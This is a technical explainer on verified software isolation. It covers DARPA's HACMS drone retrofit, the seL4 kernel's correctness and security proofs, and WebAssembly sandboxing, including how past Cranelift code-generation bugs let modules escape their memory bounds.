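The engineers rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software as native components, which run directly on seL4 without a guest operating system. This leaves much less code to attack and makes the software faster. It also makes the critical parts small enough to check more rigorously, with methods ranging from thorough testing to full verification.

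The HACMS team left the camera and Wi-Fi software in a Linux virtual machine. Rewriting it would have taken more work, and the gain would have been smaller because the virtual machine already confined it.

### Step 4: the argument for the whole system

The last step is to work out what the finished system guarantees, given how the engineers built each part and what it can reach. An attacker who controls one part could do the following:

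| Part | How the engineers built it | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, cryptography and mission management | Rewrote it in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors | Command the flight |
| Network component | Combined new C code with existing libraries | Alter or invent packets, but not forge an authorised command, because the traffic is encrypted |
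| Camera virtual machine | Kept ordinary Linux and expected it to have flaws | Send false data to the mission manager, which checks it |

The helicopter's guarantee is weaker than the quadcopter's because the helicopter's camera has a channel to the mission manager. McKenna reports that the camera can lock onto a point on the ground, work out its position and have the aircraft circle it. The camera software is therefore meant to influence the flight, so the fourth property cannot hold in its strict form. The mission manager can reject data that makes no sense, but a plausible false position could still send the helicopter to the wrong place.

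In the last phase of HACMS, the team limited this damage with a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the helicopter's geofencing software functionally correct and that seL4 protects it from tampering. Incorrect data from the camera can then misdirect the helicopter only within the permitted area.

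The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified, because the helicopter's hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues call this "not optimal" but acceptable, since the mission computer separates the flight computer from the outside world. VxWorks is still part of the trusted computing base for safe flight. The layout makes it hard to attack but doesn't protect against its ordinary bugs. On the quadcopter, the team could instead use eChronos, a small verified operating system.

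### Rewriting the quadcopter

For the quadcopter, the researchers instead began by rewriting most of the software, about 80,000 lines, using languages and tools meant to rule out whole classes of error. According to DARPA, the original had about 100,000 lines. At the end of this first phase, the quadcopter had almost no untrusted code left, but the rewrite had removed some functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation.

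In the second phase, the researchers added unverified software, a Linux vision application with direct access to the camera and Wi-Fi hardware. Designers can rarely replace all the software in a real system, so the researchers wanted to see whether the verified components could protect themselves from the rest. Few builders could manage the first phase's approach for a large application, and the second phase is closer to the situation most of them face.

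### Keeping the code in line with the diagram

The argument about the four properties refers to a diagram with a few boxes and lines. The running system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and one wrong entry could create a channel that the diagram does not show. The team therefore generated as much as possible from a single description.

They wrote this description in AADL, a language for describing the hardware and software of embedded systems. The description covers the components, their interfaces, the connections between them, and when each one runs. It leaves out what happens inside a component, which keeps it small enough to analyse.

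A tool called AGREE checks how the components behave together. Each component has a contract stating what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. Suppose one component guarantees that it forwards only authenticated commands, and the next guarantees that it acts only on commands from the first. AGREE can then prove that the pair acts only on authenticated commands, without examining the code of either. If the proof fails, AGREE produces a scenario that violates the requirement. Engineers still have to show by other means, such as testing, that the code of each basic component meets its contract.

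Boeing's helicopter uses a standard protocol that lets several ground stations share control of an aircraft. For example, one station might be allowed to move the camera, while another can also set the route. Cofer and colleagues used AGREE to verify on the model that the helicopter grants each station only the level of control it should have and ignores commands above that level.

For claims that are harder to state as formulas, a tool called Resolute builds an assurance case, an argument that breaks a claim into smaller claims and evidence. For example, the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground depends on the encryption algorithm and on the path from decryption to execution. Resolute traces that path through the AADL model and rechecks it whenever the model changes.

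The new components needed a safer language than C, so they were written in Ivory. Ivory has no pointer arithmetic, its arrays have fixed lengths, and its programs cannot request extra memory while running. These restrictions prevent the memory errors that attackers often use to take over C programs. They do not prevent wrong calculations, so an Ivory program without memory errors can still steer the aircraft the wrong way.

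Finally, a tool called Trusted Build generated the system image from the AADL model, including the connecting code and the settings for each operating system. On seL4, a component framework called CAmkES turns the model's components and connections into kernel objects and access rights. It also generates proofs that these objects and rights match the model, so this step adds little to the trusted computing base.

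### What the Red Team tried

Each of the programme's three phases lasted 18 months and ended with a Red Team assessment. The Red Team had six weeks and all the source code and design documents. Its members also took part in design meetings, according to Fisher's short summary, *DARPA's HACMS Program*. They tried to break in and reported problems so that the engineers could fix them in the next version.

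After the first phase, the Red Team tried to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed. The second phase set a harder test on both aircraft by giving the attackers root access to the Linux compartment, where they could install any program and run it with full administrator rights. They could wreck the camera software, but after six weeks they had not broken out of the compartment or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the vision application, but the flight-critical functions kept running.

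Root access let the attackers choose which program ran in the remainder, which made this a good test of the kernel. It also meant they did not have to use their six weeks to break into Linux, which the engineers already expected to be possible.

In February 2017 the engineers repeated the test on the helicopter during a flight from a Boeing facility in Mesa, Arizona. A safety pilot on board could override the autonomous system but never touched the controls. One attack used an infected USB device, like the one that had disabled the camera before the retrofit. The other started in the camera software, as if a supplier had delivered it with malicious code inside, and tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely.

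The Red Team concluded in its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, that the aircraft could withstand most kinds of attack, and that such resilience was "rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase. This finding does not cover the parts that the engineers had left unchanged.

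In August 2021, DARPA invited anyone at DEF CON, a hacker convention, to try to take over the quadcopter. Nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The organisers had disabled flight, partly to comply with safety regulations. Attackers could still crash the camera software or its whole virtual machine, which the ground station could restart. A challenge at a convention is weaker evidence than six weeks of work by professionals who knew the design in detail.

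Anderson's 1972 warning applies to all these tests, because a failed attack does not show that the next one will fail. The tests were still useful for finding mistakes that a proof could not reveal, such as a missing assumption or a badly designed interface. The proofs cover programs the Red Team never thought to try.

### Proofs, tests and informal arguments

The strongest proofs in HACMS cover the seL4 kernel and how its configuration enforces the component diagram. The AGREE proofs cover the AADL model, and they apply to the aircraft only if the code meets its contracts. The Ivory language rules out memory errors in the components written in it.

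Fisher and colleagues also report proofs about the quadcopter as a whole. One shows that it discards every malformed or unauthenticated message. Another shows that every well-formed, authenticated message it receives eventually affects the motors. This is a liveness property, which no monitor could have enforced on an unknown program. The researchers could prove it because they had written the software that carries messages to the motors.

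Much of the rest depended on testing. Flight tests showed that the new software met its deadlines, and the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. The network component was ordinary C, and most of the Trusted Build tool had no proof. The argument for the four properties also depends on the cryptography component working correctly, which Ivory's restrictions do not establish.

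*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the link between the proofs and the high-level security analysis "remains informal". People looked at the diagram, reasoned about who could send what to whom, and concluded that the properties held. The proofs about generated communication code also covered only some of the available channel types. So there is no single theorem establishing that only authorised commands reach the helicopter's flight computer, although the engineers believed one was feasible.

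The method also has limits that better tools would not remove. It works when the layout of the components can enforce the property, perhaps with help from a few small trusted components. It is less useful if the layout changes while the system runs, or if the property depends on many trusted components or very large ones.

### Authorised commands that do harm

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that an authorised user may issue any command. An authentic, well-formed command can still damage the aircraft. One example is opening a drone's parachute while it is climbing, which common flight software allows even though its documentation says not to. A disgruntled employee or an attacker who controls the ground station could send such a command.

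Amorim and colleagues address this with a monitor that checks each command against rules about its timing, order and values before the flight software receives it. An attacker who has taken over the drone's network software could try to bypass the monitor, so the design uses seL4 to separate the network software from the monitor and the flight software. This separation addresses Anderson's requirement that the check must always happen. They built the design for two widely used flight programs and ran it on emulated hardware.

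The two teams disagree about what the enforcement kernel should protect. Cofer and colleagues did not want software to overrule a military operator, who might have a good reason for a destructive command. A delivery company would probably accept a rule that parachutes stay closed during a climb. The HACMS geofence was already a limited rule of this kind, since it restricted where the aircraft could go whatever commands other software sent. But somebody has to write each new rule correctly, and a wrong rule could block a command in an emergency.

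### From HACMS to PROVERS

The same team, led by the company now called Collins Aerospace, then worked on CASE, a DARPA programme that aimed to design this kind of protection into systems from the start. The seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025* (2025) lists a third programme, PROVERS, as current. According to Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, PROVERS aims to build verification tools into the ordinary development process for engineers who are not specialists in formal methods.

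*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports a first trial with RapidEdge, Collins's software for coordinating several drones. An operator sets a goal, and RapidEdge decides how each drone should fly and sends guidance commands to its autopilot. The team ran RapidEdge unmodified in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. It ran on a real circuit board, while other computers simulated the aircraft and their payloads.

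The trial resembled the first step of the helicopter's retrofit. Cofer lists security benefits, including isolation and a single exposed interface, which would protect any other software that later shares the computer. But the RapidEdge code on seL4 was all in one compartment, so a flaw in one part could still affect the guidance commands. The software also needs several processor cores to run fast enough. seL4's support for multiple cores was still under development, so the team ran two of the RapidEdge applications outside seL4, in the simulation. Planned next steps include firewalls, a monitor for unusual behaviour, and a separate virtual machine for new functions.

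Work in 2026 has focused on tools and missing proofs. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies seL4, completed the kernel's security proofs for AArch64, one of the two processor types that RapidEdge supports. The abstracts for the seL4 Summit (2026) describe HAMR, a tool that generates code for seL4 from a system model and adds monitors that check component contracts while the system runs. Engineers are applying it to RapidEdge. In another abstract, the company Galois reports verifying an existing Ethernet driver with a tool that matured during PROVERS. Such drivers were among the parts HACMS had left unverified.

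The PROVERS researchers are also using language models to write system models, contracts and code, which verification tools then check. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the controller of an infant incubator. Without guidance, a coding model ran for 33 minutes and used about 19 million tokens, or fragments of text, but didn't finish one block of contracts. After the researchers gave it rules drawn from a worked example, it produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of English requirements.

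In a second experiment, the code initially had about 17 type errors. The model repaired them, and the program passed every formal check in under 20 minutes. Such checks can catch code that breaks its contract, but if the model misinterpreted the English and wrote the wrong contract, the code can pass and still do the wrong thing. Tahat and colleagues therefore want models and contracts that people can inspect. As of May 2026, they had not yet extended the system to generate verified Rust code for seL4.

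## Proving the isolation kernel: seL4

The argument for the HACMS quadcopter depends on the camera software being able to reach the flight computer only through the cryptography component. The seL4 kernel must enforce this restriction whatever the camera software does. Researchers have proved that it can, using a chain of separate proofs from a specification down to the code. Each proof has its own conditions, and a system that violates one can leak or fail even though the kernel is correct.

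### What the kernel has to specify

seL4's specification does not mention cameras, files or encryption. It covers threads, which are the units of running code, and address spaces, which determine the memory a thread can reach. It also covers messages and signals between threads, interrupts, and the capabilities that control access to all of these. Heiser explains that the designers left out anything that a program outside the kernel could do instead, so seL4 has no file system, no networking and no drivers for ordinary devices.

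The kernel keeps a record, called a kernel object, for each thread, page of memory and communication channel. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one object and gives the right to use it in specific ways, such as reading a page but not writing to it. The kernel stores capabilities in its own memory, and a program refers to them by position, for example "the capability in slot 5". *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) points out that a program can make up a slot number but not a capability. If slot 5 is empty or its capability lacks the necessary right, the kernel rejects the request. A program's capabilities make up its row in Anderson's table of subjects and objects.

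The kernel also avoids managing memory. Many kernels allocate their records from a shared pool, which one program can use up. seL4 hands all free memory to the first program that runs, and that program distributes it to the others. To create a thread, a program must give the kernel some of its own memory for the thread's record, so a program that creates thousands of threads can use up only its own memory.

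### Two components and one channel

Suppose a camera program, A, sends pictures to a recorder, B. They share an endpoint, the kernel object through which threads exchange messages. A has a capability to send through the endpoint and B has one to receive. Neither has a capability to the other's memory or threads. Each can then change the following:

| What might change | While A runs | While B runs |
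|---|---|---|
| Its own memory, registers and capabilities | Anything | Anything |
| The other's private memory and capabilities | Nothing | Nothing |
| The other's thread as it waits at the endpoint | A can deliver a message to B and set B running, or sometimes cancel B's wait | B can take A's message and set A running again, or sometimes cancel A's wait |
| The endpoint's queue of waiting threads | A can change it | B can change it |
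| The rest of the system | Nothing | Nothing |

A message goes into B's registers and message buffer only when B is waiting for one, so A cannot overwrite the buffer while B is working on the previous picture.

The table depends only on the capabilities, so it stays the same if an attacker replaces the camera program. The table does not limit what the message contains, so a malformed picture could crash B even when the kernel works correctly.

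### From the specification to the C code

The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does to kernel objects, but not how the code does it. In 2009 the seL4 team completed a proof that the C code refines this specification, a property they call functional correctness.

The proof treats both the specification and the code as machines that move from one state to another. A step can be a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, or an interrupt, or an ordinary read or write by a program. Write Spec(s, a) for the set of states that the specification allows after a sequence of steps a from state s, and Code(s, a) for the states that the C code can reach. The code refines the specification if, for every s and a:

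Code(s, a) ⊆ Spec(s, a)

If the specification permits either of two error codes in reply to a bad request, code that always returns the same one still meets it. Crashing or overwriting another thread's record would violate the specification, which includes no such outcome. A single proof that the code meets the specification therefore rules out buffer overflows, null pointer errors and many other kinds of bug.

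Refinement also makes later proofs easier, because researchers can work with the specification and carry the result down to the code. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues give an example in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*. When a program copies a capability, the kernel records where the copy came from, so that the owner can later revoke it. The specification has a simple map from each copy to its parent. The C code keeps the capabilities in a linked list, so a program that deletes one of its own can change a pointer stored with another program's capability. A proof about the C code would have to show that this change is harmless. In the specification, the deletion affects only the program's own entries.

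### From C to machine code

A compiler could mistranslate correct C code. A verified C compiler, CompCert, already existed, but its proof used a different logic and a different formal interpretation of C, so it did not fit together with the seL4 proofs. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, left the ordinary GCC compiler unverified and checked its output instead. Their method, called translation validation, has three steps:

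1. A tool turns each C function into a graph of simple steps, such as adding two numbers or choosing a branch.
2. A decompiler turns the machine code for the same function into a graph of the same kind. It uses a formal model of the Arm processor's instructions and proves that the graph matches the machine code.
3. A third tool asks a solver to find equivalent inputs for which the two graphs give different results. If the solver shows that there are none, the machine code matches the C.

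Loops need extra work because a solver cannot check an unlimited number of iterations. A search program guesses how the variables in the two versions of a loop correspond, and the tool then tries to prove the guess by induction. A wrong guess only makes the proof fail, so nobody has to trust the search program.

The method removes the compiler from the trusted computing base but adds the comparison tool. The method does not cover hand-written assembly code or the instructions that control hardware directly. The 2013 proof also required a lower optimisation level than seL4 normally used, which made system calls 15 to 20 per cent slower.

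The tool has since fallen behind changes in seL4 and GCC, and *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) described a rewrite to catch up. The new proof checker was complete, but the proof search was still unfinished. Support for 64-bit Arm and for the higher optimisation level was still a goal.

### Authority confinement

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification lets B obtain a capability to A's memory. Further proofs rule this out by comparing the system's state with a policy.

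A policy p is a set of triples such as (A, send, E), which means that A may send through endpoint E. Each label, such as A, stands for all the objects of one component, so a short policy can cover tens of thousands of capabilities. The set auth(s) contains the triples for all rights that exist in state s. These include rights that do not appear as capabilities, such as the right of a thread that is waiting to finish sending a message.

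Authority confinement means that, for every state s′ that the kernel can reach from s in one call:

If auth(s) ⊆ p, then auth(s′) ⊆ p.

The result of one call is the starting point for the next, so the policy remains an upper limit as long as its conditions hold. In the example, p gives B no right to write to A's memory, so B can never acquire one.

Sewell and colleagues proved this for policies that meet four conditions:

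- The running component has every right over itself.
- It does not have complete control over any other component.
- No channel between components carries capabilities. The right to send capabilities through an endpoint is called Grant, and two components joined by Grant count as one.
- The running component may trigger the message that announces an interrupt, because a device can interrupt at any time.

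The restriction on Grant prevents a component from giving another component a right that the policy denies to the recipient. A sender could also place a capability in the receiver's store and later withdraw it, which would give the sender some control over the receiver. Sewell and colleagues thought a receiver might be able to guard against this, but knew of no use that justified the complexity.

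### Integrity

Integrity limits what a component can change. Suppose A is running and the system moves from state s to state s′. For each kernel object or memory location x, at least one of these must be true:

- x belongs to A.
- x has the same value in s′ as in s.
- The policy permits A to make this particular change, such as delivering a message to B while B waits.

The theorem requires the same conditions as authority confinement. Because it holds for each kernel call, it also holds for a sequence of calls.

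The proof does not refer to component A's code. Sewell and colleagues saw this as especially useful for a component such as Linux, which has millions of lines of code that nobody could verify. An engineer proving something about another component can use the theorem to show what Linux leaves unchanged.

Some trusted components need more access than the theorem's conditions allow. Sewell and colleagues discuss a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. An untrusted copy of Linux routes the traffic. When the user switches networks, a small manager destroys that copy and starts a fresh one connected to the other network. The manager has access to both networks and complete control over the router, so the theorem does not apply while the manager runs. Engineers have to verify the manager's code for the steps when it runs, but they can use the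 theorem for the steps in between and do not need a specification of the router.

### Confidentiality

Confidentiality limits what a component can learn. It is a form of noninterference, so proving it requires comparing different runs of the system. Murray and colleagues proved confidentiality for seL4's C code by reducing the comparison of whole runs to a comparison of single steps.

Take two possible states of the system, s and t, and let R be the component that is running in both. Write B(s) for everything that B can observe in state s, either directly or through a system call. Write R(s) likewise for R, and Sched(s) for the private data of the scheduler, which decides whose turn it is. After one step from each state, the new states are s′ and t′. The condition is:

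If B(s) = B(t) and Sched(s) = Sched(t), and also R(s) = R(t) whenever R may inform B, then B(s′) = B(t′).

What B observes after a step can depend on R only if the policy allows information to flow from R to B. When the policy does not allow that flow, the integrity theorem proves this by showing that R's step leaves everything B can observe unchanged. This is the same idea as Rushby's condition BLACK(*op*(s)) = BLACK(s).

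The policy can also allow indirect flows without allowing direct ones. On the quadcopter, for example, information can flow from the camera to the bus component only through the cryptography component.

Code can leak a secret through a choice that its specification leaves open, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit. Murray and colleagues found several places where the specification left such a choice open and a program could observe the result. They made the specification more exact there and repaired the earlier proofs to match.

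The camera and recorder show how confidentiality differs from integrity. The recorder cannot write to the camera, but the camera has to wait until the recorder is ready for a message, and that wait reveals information about the recorder. The confidentiality proof therefore treats an endpoint as a two-way channel. If no information about the recorder may reach the camera, the designer can use a page of memory that the camera writes and the recorder only reads, together with a signal that never makes the sender wait. Murray and colleagues proved that these have no hidden return path through data the kernel stores.

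Their theorem has stricter conditions than integrity:

- The kernel gives each group of components, called a domain, fixed turns on the processor. The theorem applies between domains, not between two threads in the same domain.
- Only the timer may interrupt, so drivers have to keep checking their devices.
- Channels between domains are permanent, because deleting one would send a signal to the other side.
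- Devices do not write directly to memory.

Even then, the theorem does not cover leaks through timing, and it allows every domain to know the schedule.

The fixed turns made the theorem hard to use, because developers had to compile one schedule into the kernel for the life of the system. In June 2026 Proofcraft delivered and verified a version that can switch between several fixed schedules, for example with long turns while virtual machines start up and shorter ones afterwards.

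### How a correct kernel can have the wrong settings

All three theorems assume that the system starts in a state that matches the policy. When seL4 starts, the first program has capabilities to everything and distributes them to the others. If that program mistakenly gives the camera software access to the memory holding the encryption keys, the kernel will correctly let the camera software read them. The theorems remain true, but they no longer apply to the policy the designer intended.

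The component framework CAmkES, which the HACMS team used, reduces this risk by deriving the capabilities from the architecture diagram:

1. The designer lists the components and the connections between them.
2. CAmkES gives each component at least one thread, an address space and a store of capabilities. It turns a remote call into an endpoint, shared data into a shared page of memory, and an event into a signal.
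3. It writes out every object and capability in capDL, a language for describing how a system distributes capabilities.
4. It generates a proof that the capDL description matches the diagram. The proof groups the objects by component, works out which groups have rights over which others, and shows that these connections are the same as the ones the designer drew.
5. When the system starts, a program called the initialiser reads the capDL description and creates the objects and capabilities.

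If the camera has no connection to the bus in the diagram, the proof in step 4 shows that it has none in the capDL description either. Authority confinement then ensures that it never gains one, provided the initialiser works correctly.

The initialiser is less thoroughly verified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports a proof that a precise model of the initialiser produces the state described in capDL, but the proof does not cover the initialiser's code. A bug in that code could still create an extra capability.

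CAmkES also generates code that packs a remote call into a message and unpacks it on the other side. If this code is correct, a remote call should behave as if the caller had called the function directly. The team had demonstrated an end-to-end proof of this for only one type of remote-call connector. They expected the proofs for shared data and events to be easier because the generated code is simpler.

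### What a program can expect from a system call

To verify the cryptography component, a designer has to know exactly what happens when the component calls the kernel. The reference manual describes this in English, but the seL4 proofs do not show that the kernel behaves as a programmer would expect from the manual. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes this as a gap between the kernel and the programs that run on it.

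Proofs about programs usually describe a call by what must be true before it and what will be true after it. For seL4's Recv call, which collects a signal, a simplified version might be:

{a signal is waiting} Recv {the caller has the signal, and nothing else it relies on has changed}

The refinement proof shows that the C code matches the abstract specification. Nobody had proved that the specification implies statements like this one, so the researchers who verified the main loop of Microkit, a toolkit for building systems on seL4, had to assume them. The company Galois had the same problem with its Ethernet driver, according to the seL4 Summit abstracts, and replaced the system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications.

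The hardest cases are calls that have to wait. If no signal is ready, Recv stops the calling program until another program sends one. The programmer sees one call, but the kernel handles both the Recv that stops the caller and the Signal that wakes it, and it may handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts in between. A proof has to show that none of these disturbs what the waiting program relies on. Sison found no earlier kernel project that had proved this for a call that waits for another program. The proofs for a few important seL4 cases were almost complete in 2026.

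This gap affects the small trusted components, whose proofs have to use facts about system calls. It does not weaken the confinement of the camera software, because the security theorems do not depend on the manual. For now, testing covers part of the gap. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that developers test even the verified code, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended.

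### Which versions have which proofs

A proof for one processor does not automatically apply to another, because parts of the kernel differ. Optional features also change the code. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with results that Proofcraft announced later in 2026.

| Processor and configuration | Proved by the end of 2026 | Not yet proved, or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
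| 32-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code, system initialisation | The initialiser's own code |
| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit Arm with hypervisor mode | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Machine code; work on system initialisation has started |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | System initialisation; sources differ on machine code |
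| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit Intel | Functional correctness, without the optimised path for messages | Integrity and confidentiality |

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a machine-code proof for 64-bit RISC-V, but the Foundation's table does not.

Hypervisor mode uses the processor's support for virtual machines, so it matters to anyone who wants to confine a whole copy of Linux. Of the configurations in the table, only 64-bit Arm has both hypervisor mode and the security theorems. Proofcraft completed the last of these proofs, for confidentiality, in August 2026. Barry (2026) explains that virtual processors and floating-point units made the work harder because their contents can remain in physical registers when the kernel switches to another program. The proof had to show that no information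 from them reaches the next program.

The mixed-criticality configuration lets a designer limit how much processor time each thread uses. In Heiser's example, an Ethernet driver gets at most 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves enough time for a control loop to meet its deadline. A reserve controller in a Simplex design needs this kind of guarantee. In March 2026 Heiser expected the verification to finish in 2027, but Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof on RISC-V in June 2026 and plans to adapt it to 64-bit Arm next.

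No seL4 configuration yet has all the proofs needed for a drone that requires both a confined copy of Linux and guaranteed processor time. The designer has to decide which guarantee matters more, or rely on testing for part of the kernel.

The proofs also cover only one processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

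### Other verified kernels

INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial separation kernel that Murray and colleagues compared with seL4 in 2013, also has a machine-checked proof about information flow. That proof applied to a detailed handwritten model, and only a careful informal argument connected the model to the code. The proof might therefore not hold for the code if the code contained a mistake or someone later changed it without updating the model. With seL4, a computer can recheck the connection between model and code after each change.

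The CertiKOS research project verified a kernel framework for concurrent programs. Sison credits it with what appears to be the only earlier proof about a system call that waits, though that call waits for input or output rather than for another program.

Heiser (2026) argues that seL4 has an advantage over all other verified kernels because it uses capabilities, while the others control access with lists of who may use each object. Suppose a print service may write to its users' output files and to its own billing record, and a user asks it to put the output in the billing record. A kernel that uses lists allows the service to overwrite the record because the service has permission to write there. On a capability system, the service can use the capability for that user's output, which gives no access to the billing record. The service still has to choose the correct capability, so protecting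 the record depends partly on the service's code in either design.

Newer projects can build on seL4 instead of verifying another kernel from scratch. Neutrality is doing this with Atoll, a hypervisor meant to isolate cloud customers' workloads from one another. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Atoll extends seL4's correctness proof and its support for commercial hardware.

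## Confining code in a WebAssembly sandbox

A separation kernel such as seL4 gives each component its own address space, so components can call one another only through the kernel. That can be too slow for a program that calls an image decoder thousands of times a second. The alternative is to run trusted and untrusted code in the same process and confine the untrusted code with checks in its machine code. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) write in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* that calls between the two have little more overhead than an ordinary function call.

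This technique, called software fault isolation, dates from the early 1990s. A tool adds a check wherever an instruction might read, write or jump outside the sandbox, and ensures that the program cannot jump over the check. WebAssembly, or Wasm, builds the technique into a program format that many kinds of machines can run. It began in web browsers. The content delivery networks Fastly and Cloudflare now use it to run many customers' programs in a single process, and Mozilla uses it to confine some of the C libraries in Firefox.

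### What a module can reach

WebAssembly (Wasm) is the instruction set of an imaginary processor. One compiler turns a program in C, Rust, Go or another language into Wasm, and a second compiler turns the Wasm into machine code for a real processor. Wasm has fewer than 200 instructions, while the processors in most servers have well over a thousand, so Wasm programs are much easier to analyse.

A unit of Wasm code is a module. The software that loads it and sets up its memory is the runtime, and the program that uses it is the host. Four rules confine a module:

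- *Memory.* A module keeps its data in its linear memory, a single row of bytes numbered from zero. Its load and store instructions take a position in this row and cannot name any other address in the process.
- *Calls.* A module can call a function by name or pick one from a table by number. In the second case, the compiled code first checks that the number is in the table and that the function has the expected type.
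- *The call stack.* Return addresses, which record where to continue after a function ends, are outside the linear memory. A module therefore cannot overwrite one, which is a classic way to take over a C program.
- *The outside world.* Wasm has no instruction for opening a file or sending a message. A module can do such things only by calling the host functions it has been given.

The document viewer from the first section could run as a module with two host functions, one to read the chosen file and one to draw in the window.

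### One memory access in numbers

A Wasm load instruction adds two numbers, an index *i* that the program computes and a constant *c* written into the instruction. Both are unsigned 32-bit numbers, so each is between 0 and 4,294,967,295. The machine code then reads from this address:

base + i + c

Here *base* is the real address where the module's linear memory begins. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"), by Johnson, Thien and colleagues, describes how Lucet, a compiler and runtime used at Fastly, makes this safe. Lucet reserves 8 GiB of addresses for each module (1 GiB is 2³⁰ bytes). The first 4 GiB are the linear memory, and the other 4 GiB are a guard region that the operating system marks as inaccessible.

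| i | c | Distance from base | Where the access lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72 | 1,072 | Linear memory |
| 4,294,967,295 | 72 | 4,294,967,367 | Guard region, 71 bytes in |
| 4,294,967,295 | 4,294,967,295 | 8,589,934,590 | Guard region, just before its end |

The last row has the largest values an attacker could choose, and their sum is still below 8 GiB (8,589,934,592 bytes). Neither value can be negative, so the access cannot land before the base. If it lands in the guard region, the processor raises a fault and the runtime stops the module. The method is fast because the program needs no comparison at each access.

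The argument depends on *i* being below 2³². The processor's registers hold 64 bits, and anything left in the upper half of the register holding *i* would become part of the address. The compiler therefore has to make sure that the upper half is zero before every access. If it fails even once, a module might reach any address in the process.

### The Cranelift bug of 2021

Cranelift is the part of Lucet that generates machine code. It also serves Wasmtime, a runtime that the Bytecode Alliance maintains. In 2021 it had a bug, now listed as CVE-2021-32629 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Fallin (2025), in *Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm*, a talk by an engineer who works on Cranelift, traces how a module could use the bug to escape:

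1. The module computes the index 3,221,225,472, which is 3 GiB, with a 32-bit addition. On Intel-type processors such an addition also sets the upper half of the register to zero, so Cranelift leaves out the separate instruction that would do this.
2. Cranelift runs short of registers and saves the index on the stack for a while. It saves only the 32 bits that matter.
3. When it loads the index back, it uses an instruction meant for signed numbers, which fills the upper half of the register with copies of the top bit. For this index the top bit is 1, so the register now holds −1,073,741,824, or −1 GiB.
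4. The code adds this to the base and reads memory 1 GiB *before* the start of the module's own.

The shortcut in step 1 was safe as long as nothing disturbed the upper half of the register. Steps 2 and 3 disturbed it.

According to GitHub's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module* (2021), a bug in Cranelift's code generation could let a module access memory up to 2 GiB before its own. One of Wasmtime's memory allocators left a 2 GiB guard region between neighbouring modules by default, so the stray access would land in that region. A host that had reduced this spacing could have exposed one customer's data to another. Lucet's command-line tool ran only one module at a time, so there was no neighbouring module's data to read.

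Fastly's developers identified the bug after a report from Javier Cabrera Arteaga, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Fallin recalls that the first sign, in April 2021, was a server program that kept crashing inside compiled Wasm code.

### Escapes from other versions and runtimes

Bosamiya and colleagues list several similar bugs in browsers from 2017 to 2021 that a specially written module could exploit. A parsing bug in Chrome let a module read arbitrary memory, and an integer overflow in Safari let an attacker run arbitrary code.

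Cranelift had another serious bug in 2023. Suppose a module multiplies the index 1,073,741,824 by 8. The result, 8 GiB, does not fit in 32 bits, so under Wasm's rules it wraps to 0. Cranelift sometimes combined the multiplication with the memory access and did the multiplication in 64 bits. The module then accessed an address 8 GiB past the base of its memory, beyond the 6 GiB that Wasmtime protected by default. NVD's *CVE-2023-26489* gives the furthest reach as about 34 GB, far enough to read or write the memory of other modules.

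Cranelift's developers test it heavily by feeding it random programs and comparing the results with those of other Wasm implementations. They check the register allocator's output separately. Fallin reported in 2025 that a bug of this kind still turned up about once every two years.

That rate depended partly on how hard people looked. In the spring of 2026, Wasmtime's developers spent three weeks searching the code with language models, which also had to reproduce each suspected bug. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports 12 flaws, 11 of which came from this search. That was three times as many advisories as in all of 2025. Two of the flaws were critical and allowed a module to escape the sandbox, which doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. The search found nothing new after the second week.

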